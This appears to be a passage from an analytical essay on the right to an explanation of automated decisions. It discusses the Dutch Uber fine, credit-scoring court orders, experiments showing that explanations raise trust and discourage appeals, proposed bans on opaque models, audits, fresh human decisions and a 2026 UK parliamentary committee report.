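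Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers gave the drivers low ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the suspension became permanent. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that Uber had broken Article 22 by leaving these decisions entirely to software, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automation. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

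The Uber case was therefore about explanation only in a limited sense. Article 13 covers what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, including general information about the logic of automated decisions. The summary does not list Article 15, under which CK won the right to an explanation of her own result. A company could respond to the Uber decision by adding human reviewers and a fuller privacy notice without ever telling a driver the true reason for a suspension.

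Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

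The cases closest to the woman's involve credit scoring. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the European Court's standard. In November 2025, according to PPC Land, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores. These orders establish that people can force an organisation to explain itself. Whether the explanation is true is a separate dispute, and a court would need to alter files to settle it.

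More guidance may follow. In April 2026, the Dutch authority opened a consultation on a draft about the right to an explanation. The draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit them.

### Whether explanations help people or only reassure them

Even a true explanation has limited value if people can't use it to find mistakes. Marius Claudy of University College Dublin and fellow researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

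ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the study's press release, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached the result.

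A general description of the system discouraged appeals nearly as much as an account of the result did, even though it contains nothing about a person's case and so gives her almost no grounds for an appeal. The researchers found that 61% to 72% of the effect of explanations on trust came from making people feel that the court respected them.

Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on whether the rulings were right. The experiment measured trust and intentions, not whether participants could spot a mistake, so it can't show whether the appeals people gave up were justified. The ruling was also imaginary, and people who have lost real money may be harder to placate. Still, the result should worry anyone who relies on explanations as a safeguard, because nothing in it suggests that an explanation has to be true to discourage appeals.

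Experiments with people who use a model's advice are even less reassuring. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that when people estimated apartment prices with a model's help, those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

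Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to verify. A letter that reads "we found 1,120 euros of arrears in the landlord's letter of 3 May" helps in the same way because the applicant can check the landlord's letter, while "your financial history was a factor" doesn't identify anything she could check.

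A study could settle the question for benefits by giving people real refusals, some of them wrong, with and without explanations. A good explanation should increase appeals among people the office wrongly refused and reduce them among everyone else.

### Keeping opaque models out of high-stakes decisions

If nobody can faithfully explain a model's decisions, one option is to bar it from making them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, takes a strict version of this position on government use. Its *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) says that systems used to support consequential decisions "must be interpretable, explainable and auditable", and that many of the most popular AI architectures fall short. Rudin's proposed ban is narrower because it would apply only where a readable model is just as accurate. France's restriction is also narrower, covering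 only decisions that public bodies fully automate.

The best objection to a ban is that the alternative may be worse. A points table can't process a 3,000-word file, so the file would go back to a caseworker, who may be slow, inconsistent and mistaken about her own reasons. A family may lose its home while waiting four months for a well-explained grant.

Supporters can reply that a ban need only cover the step that makes the decision. A language model could still find the facts in the file, the applicant could correct them, and a readable rule could then decide the case. This works for a ban like Rudin's, but EFF's wording covers systems that only support a decision, so it would also ban the model that reads the bank letters. The narrower ban is easier to defend because it protects the applicant from hidden reasons and still lets the office use a tool whose mistakes she can see.

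### Critics of the AI Act's burden

Others think European law already requires too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticizes overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. In her view, the amending law the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 mostly delayed these demands without changing them.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to what each child doesn't yet know. He planned to stay out of Europe because he believed such a product would soon be illegal there. He was mistaken, since the Act classes software that evaluates learning as high-risk but doesn't ban it. Misjudging the rules can keep a company out of Europe just as being unable to meet them can.

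A more moderate criticism concerns how the tiers are drawn. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the Act regulates too much in some areas and too little in others, and that officials could correct this with tools already in the Act.

Most of this criticism is about the whole set of high-risk duties, including documentation, registration and risk management. Giving reasons to a refused applicant is a small part of these duties, and it requires little more than a longer letter if the office uses a readable rule. If the office uses an opaque model, giving reasons may be expensive or impossible. The critics could fairly say that the duty works as a hidden ban in such cases, which EFF would presumably welcome.

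### Accepting approximate explanations

A legislature could instead allow explanations that are mostly right, as long as the office states how often they are wrong. This is one of Rao's policy routes, and it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

One objection is that an average doesn't help the person who gets the wrong reason. If an office gives the right reason in 92% of its letters, the woman still can't tell whether hers is among the other 8%.

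Testing each letter before it goes out would partly address this. The office could remove the stated reason from her file, run the altered copy ten times, and send the letter only if the result changes. If it doesn't, an official would look at the file and decide. The stated error rate would then apply to the office's drafts, and each letter sent would have passed a test on the recipient's own file.

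A reason can pass the test and still be incomplete, and a letter that gives a true reason would fail whenever two defects were each enough for a refusal. Those failures would take up an official's time, but the applicant would still get a true reason. Error rates also have to come from tests like these, not from how often a simplified rule matches the model's result.

### Audits and a fresh human decision

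Some people would check a model's results instead of explaining how it works. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and London thought careful evidence of a system's accuracy could likewise matter more than an explanation of how it works.

An office could collect such evidence by having trained officials decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the model's output. Suppose they re-examine 400 refusals, 300 from the majority population and 100 from a minority, and find that 12 (4%) of the majority's refusals and 9 (9%) of the minority's were wrongful. The gap of five percentage points has a margin of error of about six, so it could be due to chance. With four times as many cases, the margin would fall to about three, and the same gap would be unlikely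 to be due to chance.

This kind of audit can reveal discrimination that no individual letter would show, and it doesn't require access to the model. It works less well for loans, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them anyway.

The strongest objection is that the woman wants to know whether refusing her was correct, and an audit might show only that 95% of refusals are correct. London's analogy is also weak here, because a patient can tell whether the aspirin has worked, but a refused applicant may not know that the refusal was wrong.

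A fresh human decision is the best substitute for an explanation. If an official decides the woman's case again from the beginning and writes down the reasons, the new decision replaces the model's, and the woman no longer needs to know why the model refused her. The official must not see the model's recommendation first, because he or she may follow it. At 20 minutes a file, re-deciding 10,000 refusals would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time officials for a year. A national benefits office could afford that, though it would lose part of what automation saved.

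Offering the fresh decision only on request would be cheaper, but many people would never ask. In a survey by the Dutch authority, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. The British legal charity Public Law Project makes a similar point about explanations in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, and wants public bodies to send them without waiting for a request. People are also unlikely to ask for a second decision if the first came without reasons they could question.

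*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) calls for mandatory bias assessments of high-risk systems and a "reverse burden of proof" to help victims of algorithmic discrimination. An office accused of discrimination would have to show that its model hadn't discriminated. At present, a model's opacity can protect the office, because the applicant has no way to find evidence of discrimination. Under the proposal, an office that couldn't explain or test its model would tend to lose. Some offices might have to answer for differences with innocent causes, but they can at least test the model by altering the files and rerunning them.

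### What the UK committee recommended

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which received this evidence, drew on several of these ideas in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The report describes AI systems as opaque and the existing law as "patchy and confused". It calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator, and objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the weaker organisations that use their systems.

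The committee would sort systems into tiers by risk, ban the most dangerous uses, and require advance approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent harm, in proportion to their role. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee adds that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement.

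The committee is more cautious about explanation than its language about opacity might suggest. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), an organisation using a system with significant effects would owe people a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". A British office could meet this requirement by stating only the system's role, for example that a language model reads applications and recommends a decision. The woman would still not know how the model had interpreted the note in her file.
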